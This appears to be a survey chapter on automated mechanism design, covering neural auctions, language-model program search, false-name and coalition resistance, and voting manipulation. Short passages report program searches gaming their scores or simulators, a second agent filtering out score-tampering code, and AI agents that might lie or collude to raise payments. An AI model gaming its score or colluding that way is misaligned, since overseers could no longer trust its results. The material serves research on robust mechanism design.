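A social media feed mixes advertisements with ordinary posts, and clicks on an ad depend on what appears around it. For example, an ad for outdoor equipment may get many clicks directly below a friend's post about hiking. A higher bid might move the ad to the top of the feed, away from that post, and reduce its clicks.

*MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias et al., 2026) uses a transformer to generate a set of candidate feeds without access to the bids. The operator then uses the bids to choose the candidate with the highest total value, and charges VCG payments calculated over the candidates.

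| | A's clicks | B's clicks | Total value in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed 1 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Feed 2 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The operator chooses feed 2. B pays 30 euros, the amount A loses because feed 1 was not chosen, and A pays nothing. If A exaggerates and bids 1.50 euros, feed 1 wins and A pays 40 euros for clicks worth 50. A then gains 10 euros instead of the 20 it would gain from honest bidding.

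Because the transformer doesn't receive the bids, training rewards it for producing a varied set of feeds that includes a good one for many combinations of bids. MIRT achieved a higher total value than earlier methods in every simulated environment. Under some of those earlier methods, which were trained with regret penalties, advertisers could raise their utility by more than 10% by misreporting. This is evidence that approximate truthfulness can fail in a realistic application, and it is more direct than evidence from a small auction where average regret is close to zero.

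The guarantee depends on an honest operator. An operator that looked at the bids before generating the feeds could steer the result, and advertisers would find this hard to detect.

### Looking inside a trained auction

Designers may also want to understand an auction network they have already trained. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a transformer for two bidders and five items. They trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to express the auction network's internal activity as a combination of 512 features, at most 32 of which are active for each bidder-item pair.

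They then switched each feature off, halved it or doubled it, and recalculated the auction. Changing the strength of 165 features steadily moved an outcome, such as revenue or a bidder's share of the gains, in the predicted direction. Strengthening 26 of these features significantly increased measured regret, and strengthening 17 reduced it. Doubling one feature that raised bidders' utility increased average regret by 0.033.

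A designer could use such results to find the parts of a network that make lying profitable. They are less useful for proving that no profitable lie exists, because Kong and colleagues estimate regret with a numerical search that can miss the best lie. Written explanations of the features were also unreliable. When a language model used these explanations to predict whether a feature would be active, it identified 67% of the active cases, but 37% of its positive predictions were wrong.

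### Exact guarantees and use in practice

The exact guarantees apply to different settings and have different limits:

| Method | Setting | Is truthful reporting always best? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | Several bidders and items | Only approximately | Rare values may offer large gains |
| RochetNet | One buyer, several items | Yes | Doesn't extend directly to competing buyers |
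| Neural affine maximisers | Several bidders and items | Yes | May miss the best auction |
| GemNet | Several bidders and items | Yes | The published method doesn't cover items that are worth more together than apart |
| Verified small networks | One item, correlated values | Yes, after a successful check or repair | Exact checking limits the size of the network |
| MenuNet | School places | Yes, for students | Capacity limits hold only on average |
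| MIRT | Advertising feeds | Yes, for bids | The operator must generate feeds without using the bids |

"Yes" here means only that one participant can't gain by changing one report in one round.

Use in practice is much more limited. The 2025 survey *Automated Mechanism Design* identified no major market that ran on a mechanism from very general automated design methods. Narrower optimisation is already valuable. Yahoo increased revenue by millions of dollars by tuning a single parameter of its advertising auctions. Researchers at Meta helped develop MIRT, but it was evaluated only in simulations. An and Du describe a more cautious approach for advertising markets, which trains the scores that rank the ads but keeps payments similar to those in a second-price auction. This approach loses some flexibility, but operators and advertisers can inspect its rules more easily.

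## Language models that write mechanisms

A language model can write a mechanism's rule as a short program that takes the bids and returns a winner. The program can use any formula or condition, and people can read it. With a linear program or a neural network, the designer instead fixes the form of the mechanism, such as a table of outcomes or a set of weights, and software fills in the values.

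The usual search method comes from FunSearch, a 2024 system for mathematical discovery, and its successor AlphaEvolve. The method keeps a collection of scored programs. Each round prompts a language model with a few of the better programs to write a new one, then runs and scores the result and adds it to the collection.

### A framework with a repair step

Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) applied this method to auctions in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*. The designer leaves one function blank for the model to write, such as the function that picks the winner. The designer writes repair code, which makes any program strategyproof, and scoring code, which then runs the mechanism on thousands of random sets of bids. The fixed part of the prompt opens with a statement that the model is a mechanism design expert and describes the task. The rest changes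 each round and contains earlier programs, sometimes with an instruction to combine or modify them.

For a single item, the repair is to raise the price, as Guo and colleagues later did to make small neural networks monotone. If the new price is above the winner's bid, the item stays unsold. A program that needs a lot of repair loses sales, so it scores badly and tends to drop out.

A second repair handles refunds. Suppose four bidders each want one of two identical units, which they value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Under VCG, the first two win and pay 0.4 each. If there is no seller to receive the total of 0.8, the designer wants to return as much of it as possible to the bidders. But each bidder's refund can depend only on the other bidders' bids, and total refunds must never exceed total payments.

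A generated program might set a refund of 0.5 for each of the four bidders, a total of 2. An equal cut would reduce the refunds to 0.2 each, but a bidder could then change its refund by changing its bid. To prevent this, the repair cuts each bidder's refund by the largest amount that any bid it could have made would cause. In this example, the largest cut comes from a bid of 0, which lowers the price to the lowest of the other three bids. The refunds become 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2.

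Each of these is half the lowest of the other bids, which is the rule researchers had already published for this setting. The human-written repair code can therefore turn a naive program into a reasonably good mechanism.

The table compares the best programs with earlier rules and with RegretNet, the neural network trained with a penalty for profitable lies. In the "imitation" column, Liu, Guo and Conitzer scored programs by how closely they matched a trained RegretNet.

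| Setting | Earlier rule | Generated program | Imitation | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total refund, four bidders and two units | 0.494 | 0.584 | 0.592 | 0.625 |
| Average revenue, one item and two bidders with correlated values | 0.3857 (Myerson's auction) | 0.3857 | 0.3857 | 0.3878 |

In the first setting, where VCG payments average 0.8, the generated program raised the share of those payments returned from 62% to 73%. Imitation closed only about a fifth of RegretNet's remaining lead. In the second setting, RegretNet leads by about 0.5%, and some of that lead may exist because RegretNet is only approximately strategyproof.

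### What "rediscovered" can mean

The framework's first test had a known answer. Two bidders' values came independently from the same distribution, and the model had to write a function that turns a bid into a score. The bidder with the higher score wins, unless both scores are negative. The best score is the virtual value from Myerson's auction, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

GPT-3.5-Turbo started from a function that always returned zero, tried formulas such as v − F(v)/f(v), and reached the correct formula after about 200 rounds. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and two DeepSeek models wrote the correct formula in the first or second round and, when asked, explained it with Myerson's theory. When the researchers deleted the sentence about being a mechanism design expert from the prompt, GPT-4o used trial and error instead.

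The stronger models were evidently recalling the literature, and Liu, Guo and Conitzer acknowledge that recall is little help with an unsolved problem. GPT-3.5-Turbo's slower route to the formula is better evidence that the search works, but the prompt had narrowed the problem considerably by supplying F and f as ready-made functions, fixing how scores determine the winner and limiting the code to five lines. The formula is also in many textbooks, so the model's guesses may have drawn on it. The refund result is stronger evidence of invention, because copying the published rule would have scored only 0.494.

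### Penalties without a repair

*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search without a repair step. Participants report where they live along a line, and the mechanism places facilities such as clinics to keep the average distance low. The search heavily penalizes a program if any participant's average gain from lying exceeds a small tolerance. The researchers estimated this gain from 1,000 sets of locations, with ten random lies per participant.

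With five participants and two clinics, the best program had an average cost of 0.052, compared with 0.063 for RegretNet. The program splits the participants into a left half and a right half and places a clinic at the weighted median of each. In the tested setting, the clinics always went at the first and fourth locations, and nobody could gain by lying.

With six participants, one of them can manipulate the same program by lying about their location. Suppose the participants live at kilometres 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the first three count five times as much as the others. The program places the clinics at kilometres 1 and 12. If the participant at 10 claims to live at 11.1, they join the right half and outweigh the other two there, so the program moves the second clinic to 11.1. This shortens the participant's journey from 2 km to 1.1 km.

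Thach and colleagues could construct this counterexample because they could read the code. The model's own description, a vague account of clustering and optimisation, would not have been enough.

Their results also show that a search can exploit a score that permits a little regret. In four of the twelve five-participant settings with more than one clinic, the winning program had exactly the same cost as the best rule that ignores incentives. All four programs had some measured regret, up to 0.004 in a setting where the average cost was 0.023.

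| Method | What the designer can read | With more participants | Is truthful reporting always best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | A table of outcomes | Solve again | Yes, for the listed types |
| Neural network | Very little directly | Usually train again | Depends on the design |
| Program with a regret penalty | Short code | Often runs unchanged, but may become manipulable | Known only for the lies tested |
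| Program with a repair step | Short code plus the repair | Depends on the code and the repair | Yes, if the repair is correct |

Generated programs are easier to inspect than networks, but the readable code can be misleading when a repair step then changes its output. For example, the program that sets everyone's payment to 0.5 almost never results in anyone receiving that amount after the repair. Each new problem also needs its own repair, and the two described above cover only a single item and refunds for identical units. The neural method GemNet already gives exact guarantees for several different items.

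### Hospital payment rules

*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended program search to hospital payments. An administrator's rules are short lines of code that set bonuses, capacity and the weights in a performance score. Simulated care teams respond by changing how they bill patients, which patients they accept or delay, how much effort they make and how they assign resources. The teams follow fixed types of formula and are not language models.

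Wang and colleagues first varied one rule at a time. More frequent audits reduced *up-coding* (billing patients as more complex cases than they are) but more than doubled the selection of easy patients. Raising the bonus pool from 0 to 15 moved the correlation between measured performance and the real goal, patients' true health, from −0.45 to −0.84, so higher scores became more strongly associated with worse health.

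They then let a language model edit the rules. One search maximised profit. Another had a mixed goal that rewarded funds and reputation and penalised up-coding, patient rejections and unsafe delays.

| Rules | Up-coding | Rejection rate | Waiting time | Funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking baseline | 0.758 | 0.068 | 1.784 | 7,288 |
| After search for profit | 0.807 | 0.068 | 1.786 | 7,354 |
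| Best starting rules for the mixed goal | 0.000 | 0.058 | 1.674 | 5,446 |
| After search for the mixed goal | 0.000 | 0.033 | 1.727 | 5,481 |

The mixed search eliminated up-coding and halved rejections compared with the profit-seeking baseline. But the best starting rules already had no up-coding, so the search itself mainly reduced rejections, while making waits slightly longer. When it started from only neutral rules, the search did not find a comparable policy in 200 rounds.

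The search could also edit some of the formulas for how care teams bill, triage and choose how much effort to put in. Some of the improvement may therefore come from those edits rather than from the payment rules, and a real administrator can't rewrite how doctors respond.

### Constitutions for groups of AI agents

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searched for rules in plain English. Six language-model agents in two teams gathered materials on a small grid for 40 turns. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least to its team's project. The score for a set of rules was

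0.5 × (share of the projects completed) + 0.3 × (share of agents surviving) − 0.2 × (frequency of conflict)

with a minimum of zero. Four of the six agents were always eliminated, so the highest possible score was 0.6.

Rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and a constitution that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt scored 0.332. The best evolved constitution scored 0.556, and its first rule was to deposit needed materials immediately. Messages and other social actions fell from 62% of all actions under the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules to 1% under the best evolved constitution, as agents stopped using their turns to discuss what to do.

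The search ran each candidate only twice, though the final comparison used ten runs. All the runs used one model and one environment. More importantly for mechanism design, the researchers told every agent to follow the constitution and did not test whether an agent could gain by ignoring it. One rule told agents to give surplus materials to teammates, but an agent that does so may be eliminated because it helped a teammate outrank it. The experiment therefore found good instructions for obedient agents but did not address how to give selfish agents a reason to obey.

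### Putting attacks into the loop

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose searching for rules and for ways to exploit them at the same time. One AI agent writes the rules, and a second looks for the most damaging attack on them. A simulation measures the loss, and a third agent explains which wording the attack exploited and suggests an edit. Zhang and colleagues call this explanation a "semantic gradient" because it gives a direction for changing the text, much as a gradient does for a neural network's parameters during training.

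The system saves every successful attack and accepts new rules only if, for each saved attack,

loss under the new rules ≤ loss under the old rules + ε

This stops a repair from fully reopening an old loophole, but small increases in loss can add up. If ε is 0.01, fifty revisions could raise the loss from an old attack by 0.5 without failing the test. Comparing each revision with the lowest loss achieved so far would prevent this. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

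### Rules that exploit the simulation

A search that maximises a simulated score will also exploit the simulation's mistakes. In the auction where A, B and C have values of 10, 7 and 4, suppose the simulated bidders can lower their bids by at most 10%. A first-price auction then earns at least 9 and a second-price auction earns 7, so the search selects the first-price auction. But a real AI agent in A's position that knew B's value would bid 7.01, so the extra revenue came from the limit that the programmer placed on the simulated bidders.

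Similar failures are common in other uses of program search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) quotes an AlphaEvolve user whose search raised its score by changing what the length of a list meant. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), early designs for solar structures scored extremely well because some of their tiers floated in the air. The researchers had to examine the results, correct the simulator or the score, and rerun the search.

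*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent reads each program and excludes those that cheat. This can catch code that tampers with the scoring. It is less likely to help in the auction example, because the first-price rule is ordinary code and the problem is with the bidders.

### Searching for counterexamples

Program search is more reliable when researchers can check its output completely. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to study a known mechanism in which a coin toss decides whether the buyer or the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Work in 2021 had found a case where the possible gains from trade were about 2.02 times the gains the mechanism achieved, which disproved the earlier belief that it always achieves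 at least half.

Cai and colleagues searched for a worse case rather than a better mechanism. They fixed the distribution of the buyer's value so that the value is at least m with probability 1/m, up to a maximum of 20,000. A seller with a cost of 100 then earns most by asking for 20,000, which the buyer accepts with probability 1 in 20,000. The average gain from trade is just under 1, whereas trading whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost would yield about 5.3.

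The language model wrote programs that generate the distribution of sellers' costs. The best program combined two power laws and varied the exponent of one with a sine wave. The possible gains averaged 1.2322 and the mechanism achieved 0.5939, a ratio of 2.0749. A further search that changed the buyer's distribution reached a ratio of 2.08.

To rule out numerical error, the researchers rounded all probabilities to multiples of 10⁻¹⁵ and used integer arithmetic. They calculated the best offer for every possible value and cost, then added up the gains exactly. This proves the result for the rounded distribution, and one example is enough to prove that the worst ratio is at least this high. An earlier theorem caps the worst ratio at 3.15.

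Language models also contribute to proofs in this field. GPT-6 Pro wrote the detailed proofs of two theorems in Liu and colleagues' work on multi-item auctions, after the authors had determined the methods and key steps. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol produced the first versions of several worst-case examples in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026). According to *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Gemini extended a revelation principle for Dütting and colleagues' token auctions from fractional bids to all real-valued bids.

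### What a machine-checked proof would add

A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof once someone has written the theorem and proof in its formal language. For a generated auction, the theorem would cover every type and every false report, including lies never tested in simulation, and would hold however clever the bidders became.

Such proofs are becoming practical. Garg (2026) used language models to formalise 20 research papers in economics and computation, and parts of 4 more, in a library called *EconCSLib*. The library contains nearly a million lines of code, including definitions of truthful auctions and VCG. Formalising one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. Bei and colleagues built a smaller library, also called *EconCSLib*, in which human experts write the main definitions. It has over 40,000 lines and 1,300 theorems and lemmas.

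Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the designer meant, and Garg reports that errors are most common in translating that meaning into a formal statement. For example, if a statement of strategyproofness covers only whole-number bids, Lean would accept a correct proof of it even if a bidder could gain by bidding 6.5. A person therefore still has to read the definitions and the theorem statement, but not the proof.

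The theorem must also describe the software that runs. In the framework's published example, the single-item repair tests bids in steps of 0.00001, so it could miss a narrower range in which a higher bid loses. A proof that assumes an exact threshold would not cover that code. Parts of an argument can also go unchecked. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026) has machine-checked proofs of its main theorems but relies on a published result for the convergence of its algorithm.

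The repair step is a good place to start formally verifying generated mechanisms. Liu, Guo and Conitzer proved by hand that their refund repair makes *any* generated program strategyproof, so a single formal proof would cover all future programs. That proof would not show that the resulting mechanism performs well or resists attacks outside the definition of strategyproofness. For example, one user with two accounts could still win both items for free in a formally verified VCG auction.

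## Searching for resistance to wider attacks

Like the formally verified VCG auction, most automatically designed mechanisms are vulnerable to attacks that involve more than one report. The survey *Automated Mechanism Design* sets out the standard problem, in which the constraints ensure only that no single participant can gain by misreporting and that none loses by taking part. To protect against other attacks, a designer has to add further constraints to the search or include simulated opponents that carry out those attacks.

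### Adding attacks as constraints

Suppose ten participants have 100 possible types each. For each combination of true types, the designer has to rule out 10 × 99 = 990 lies by single participants. If each participant can use two names, the designer has to rule out up to 100,000 pairs of reports, and with three names, up to 10 million sets of three. If participants can collude, the 45 possible pairs can tell about 450,000 joint lies, and the 120 possible groups of three can tell about 120 million.

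A participant who adds a false name turns an auction with ten reports into one with eleven, so the designer also has to work out the rules for both sizes together. False names matter most when items are worth more as a set, which is also when the list of types is longest. Three items can form seven bundles, and ten possible values for each bundle give up to 10 million types.

The constraints needed to prevent coalitions from manipulating a mechanism depend on whether members can pay one another. If they can, the mechanism must ensure that no joint lie raises the members' total utility. A linear program can include this condition, but when each agent's type is a single number, Goldberg and Hartline's theorem implies that few mechanisms satisfy it other than those with prices fixed in advance.

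To resist coalitions whose members can't pay one another, a mechanism must ensure that every joint lie leaves at least one member no better off. A linear program can't express this either-or condition. Suppose that when A and B lie together, A gains 3 and B loses 1 under one mechanism, while A loses 1 and B gains 3 under another. Each mechanism resists the lie because one member would refuse. But if the operator tosses a coin to choose between the mechanisms, both members gain 1 on average. A mixture of coalition-resistant mechanisms may therefore not resist coalitions, although a mixture of truthful mechanisms is always truthful.

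### Learned auctions that resist false names

*Automated Mechanism Design for False-name-proof Combinatorial Auctions* (Omori, Saito and colleagues, 2008) proposed searching for false-name-proof auctions by computer. Sakurai, Oyama and colleagues (2019) were the first to use machine learning for this, in *Deep False-Name-Proof Auction Mechanisms*. They took RegretNet, which penalises profitable lies during training, and added a second penalty of the same form for profitable false names. For each set of values, they drew 100 random misreports and 100 random false-name bids.

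The researchers' neural network had a fixed number of inputs and accepted three bids for two items, so three real bidders would leave no room for a fourth name. The researchers therefore removed one bidder and let one of the remaining two bid under two names, which gives six cases. The auction's resistance to false names covers at most three names in total.

In the main test, each bidder had one of seven valuations, one of which was 10 for the pair of items and nothing for either alone. The table shows what a bidder with this valuation gains against a rival who bids 8.4 for the pair. The hand-designed auction is Iwasaki and colleagues' auction that sells at most two items separately.

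| Auction | One honest bid | Two names, each bidding 5 for a different item |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Hand-designed | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Learned | 1.37 | −0.65 or 0.48 |

The last entry depends on how the operator draws the winners. The learned auction gives the first name its item with probability 0.858, the second name its item with probability 0.796, and the rival the pair with probability 0.142. Sakurai and colleagues multiply the first two probabilities, as if the draws were independent, and get −0.65. But the draws can't be independent, because the first name wins whenever the rival loses. The two names therefore win together with probability 0.796, and the bidder gains 7.96 − 7.48 = 0.48, still less than it gains by bidding honestly.

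Sakurai and colleagues report that they checked every false-name bid in this setting and found none that was profitable. Such a check amounts to a proof when the list of valuations is short. However, if the check multiplied probabilities throughout, the other cases need checking again.

They also trained an auction for values that could fall anywhere in a range, so nobody can check every case. They state that it is false-name-proof, but their evidence is the training and three sets of bids. If one in a thousand false-name bids were profitable for some set of values, 100 random tries would miss all of them about 90% of the time. RegretNet's search for lies at least improves each one step by step.

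### When beliefs are slightly wrong

A Bayesian mechanism can also fail without any new kind of attack if a participant holds beliefs the designer did not expect. The design most vulnerable to this is Crémer and McLean's, which uses side bets on correlated information to let a seller collect everything the buyers would have gained.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 10, and the seller thinks the buyer expects some public signal with 60% probability. The seller charges 10 and adds a bet that pays the buyer 40 if the signal appears and takes 60 from the buyer if it doesn't. At 60%, the bet is worth zero on average, so the buyer is just willing to take part. If the buyer actually puts the chance at 59%, it expects to lose 1 and doesn't buy.

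Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo (2015) measured a related weakness in *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*. Crémer and McLean assume that each valuation comes with a different belief about the signal. Albert and colleagues let several valuations share a belief and calculated the highest possible revenue in each case. Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be 4 or 10. If the two values come with different beliefs, the seller can earn the full average value of 7. If the beliefs are the same, the seller can't use bets to tell the values apart and can do no better than charge 10, which earns 5 on average.

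In simulations with 50 valuations, as more of them shared each belief, revenue fell quickly from 100% of the buyer's value towards the 55% that a single fixed price earns. Albert and colleagues interpret shared beliefs as a stand-in for the seller's imprecise knowledge. They recomputed the best mechanism for each degree of overlap, so their figures show how much revenue imprecision costs a seller who allows for it. A seller who doesn't may lose the sale altogether, as in the example above.

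A designer can allow for imprecision by requiring that the constraints hold for every belief in a range. A buyer's expected payoff is linear in its belief, so with one yes-or-no signal the designer only needs to check the two ends of the range. In the example, the seller could keep the same bet and cut the price to 9 if the buyer's belief could lie anywhere between 59% and 61%, or to 5 if it could lie anywhere between 55% and 65%.

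In *Robust Automated Mechanism Design* (2016), Albert, Conitzer and Stone account for imprecise estimates in their search. Their mechanisms do at least as well as *ex-post* ones, whose guarantees don't depend on beliefs. The same researchers report in *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms* (2017) that such mechanisms did significantly better in experiments than traditional designs when the buyer's value was correlated with a signal that outsiders could verify.

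### Learning beliefs while agents stay truthful

An operator that deals with the same agents many times can estimate their beliefs from their reports. In a second-price auction this is fairly safe, because a badly chosen minimum price doesn't make a one-off lie profitable. In other settings, a badly chosen rule leads agents to lie, so the operator learns from false data.

Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, address this with a method called DRAM. Their example is a firm that pays several agents to label images and can't check the answers. An agent can do the work and report honestly, do it and lie, or skip it and guess. DRAM rewards each agent according to how its report compares with the others', and repeats three steps:

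1. Estimate from past reports how the agents' observations are related.
2. Choose a range around the estimate that is very likely to contain the truth.
3. Use a linear program to find the cheapest payments that make honest work best for every possibility in the range.

As data accumulate, the range narrows and the payments fall. Han and colleagues prove that agents stay truthful with high probability. They also prove that the firm's total overpayment, relative to what it would have paid had it known the beliefs from the start, grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents times the square root of the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the total overpayment and halves the average per round. No truthful adaptive mechanism has a slower worst-case growth rate.

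The proof assumes that agents care only about the current round, but AI agents may not. An agent that expects to label thousands of images might lie early on if that raised later payments. Honesty is a best reply only if the other agents are honest. If all the agents agreed to swap "cat" and "dog", their reports would contain as much information as honest ones but would mislead anyone who took them literally.

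### Simulated opponents

A designer can predict how participants will respond to a rule and adjust the rule accordingly, instead of listing lies. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) do this with two neural networks in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*. One proposes a game's payoffs. The other, trained beforehand, predicts an equilibrium of that game and shows how it would shift if the payoffs changed slightly. Training uses this information to improve the first network. The researchers applied the same pipeline to contracts for teams, scheduling jobs on machines, and finding payoffs that lead to a given pattern of play. A single network for each task handled games with two to sixteen actions per player.

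The predicted outcome is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a coordinator recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying alone. A game can have many of these, and the method always selects the most random one because that choice is unique and usually changes smoothly with the payoffs. Real agents may settle on a different equilibrium. For example, in a second-price auction, a designer who checked only the truthful equilibrium would miss the one where A bids 0 and B bids 12. The definition also doesn't rule out a group gaining by disobeying together.

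### Find a lie, change the rule, repeat

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Incremental Mechanism Design* (2007) drops the requirement that the mechanism be truthful at every stage. The designer starts with a simple rule that participants can manipulate, finds some profitable lies, changes the outcomes that make them profitable, and then looks for more.

*Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (Conitzer, 2006) gives the example of a seller with one buyer, who values an item at 1, 2 or 3. The seller first charges whatever value the buyer reports. Suppose the search finds two lies, reporting 2 when the value is 3 and reporting 1 when the value is 2. The seller can make honesty more attractive by charging the honest buyer the price that the lie would have earned.

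| Reported value | Starting price | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

After one round, a buyer with value 3 can again gain by reporting 2, because the second change undid the effect of the first. After two rounds, no buyer can gain by lying, but the seller earns only 1. The seller could instead have made one of the lies less attractive by refusing to sell to anyone who reports 1, then removed the other by lowering the price for a report of 3 to 2. This gives a fixed price of 2, which earns 1.33 on average if the three values are equally likely. Both repairs make the mechanism strategyproof, but the choice between them affects how much the seller earns.

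The method also reproduces well-known mechanisms. If the designer starts with a first-price auction and considers every possible lie, one round produces the second-price auction, and in general VCG. Conitzer also applies the method to a shared project that costs 9, which three participants value at 8, 1 and 6. If each pays its full value at first, repairs reduce the payments to 4, 1 and 4. But a participant with a value of 3 could then gain by claiming 1. Removing such lies leads to a rule under which each pays 3, and the project goes ahead only if everyone reports at least 3. These participants would lose a project worth 15 to them, because one of them values it at only 1. Conitzer proves that no better strategyproof rule exists if it must treat participants alike and never charge them more than they report.

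The process doesn't always produce a truthful mechanism. One version of the method starts from plurality voting, in which the option with the most first-place votes wins, and adds a runoff between the top two. Voters can still gain by changing which options reach the runoff. Repairs can also fail in practice. Software agents in a 2003 trading competition bought most of their components on the first day. The organisers changed the rules for 2004 to discourage this, but the agents kept doing it, and later research suggested that no reasonable setting of a key parameter would have stopped them.

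Conitzer's examples cover only lies by single participants, but a designer could add false names and joint lies to the search. Conitzer argues that participants will have trouble finding any attack the search missed, unless they have more computing power or better algorithms than the designer. This defence is weak against AI agents because their developers may have both.

Conitzer proves that if the operator makes some of the repairs at random and keeps them secret until the reports are in, working out whether a lie would help the liar can be as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem. The proof covers only the hardest cases, and most cases may be easy.

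### Hard problems as a defence

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule might be safe in practice if computing a successful lie takes too long. They studied whether one voter who knows all the other votes can make a chosen option win. In the textbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh describe the three researchers' method, which answers this quickly for many rules. The voter ranks the chosen option first, then fills each next place with any option that can go there without beating the chosen one.

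The *Borda count* with three options gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Suppose four voters have given *a* 5 points, *b* 6 and *c* 1, and a fifth voter prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. An honest vote produces a tie between *a* and *b* at 7 points. If the voter keeps *a* first but puts *c* second and *b* third, *a* wins with 7 points to 6 for *b* and 2 for *c*.

The problem is NP-hard for some other rules, such as *instant runoff*, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Coalitions can also make the problem harder. Under the Borda count, one manipulator can find the best vote quickly, but the problem is NP-hard for two.

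NP-hardness concerns only the hardest cases, and Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to doubt that it protects typical elections:

- With five options there are only 120 possible rankings, and software can try them all.
- With 20 options there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, but the work in a known search for instant runoff grows only as 1.62 to the power of the number of options, which is about 15,500. In tests it often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of options.
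- For the Borda count, a simple method succeeds with at most one more manipulator than the minimum.
- Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved that if a rule for three or more options differs substantially from every rule that voters can't manipulate, a randomly chosen set of votes offers a profitable lie with a probability that isn't negligible.

Real votes are also more regular than random ones, which often makes manipulation easier still.

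### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

Most of these results assume that the manipulator knows everyone else's vote. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how well a voter can manipulate an election with less information. They trained over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

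Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the election, such as each candidate's number of first places, the margins between pairs of candidates, or who would win if everyone were honest. The network then gave a probability to every possible ranking of the candidates (720 rankings when there are six). Training rewarded it for favouring the rankings that would have been best for the voter. The researchers then tested whether the ranking it rated most probable gave the voter higher utility than honest voting, on average.

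The networks learned to gain a lot by manipulating the Borda count. They gained little against instant runoff, although an ideal manipulator who knew all the votes could gain considerably. Overall, the most resistant rules were *Minimax*, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and *Split Cycle*. When majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, Split Cycle ignores the narrowest of those defeats and elects whoever is then undefeated.

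This ranking differs from what the complexity results would suggest. A single voter with full information can find a manipulation of Minimax in polynomial time, while the same problem is NP-hard for instant runoff, yet the networks were worse overall at manipulating Minimax. Resistance to manipulation can depend more on how often a voter could gain by lying, and how much they must know to see it, than on worst-case computation time.

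The experiment also shows how a failed search differs from a proof. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof against any voter, including future software. The networks' failure to manipulate instant runoff is evidence only about simple networks with partial information, one manipulator and honest opponents. Holliday and colleagues found profitable lies by calculating them from the full set of votes. An operator who relies on this resistance therefore has to keep the votes secret until voting closes, and agents can defeat that precaution by telling one another how they will vote.
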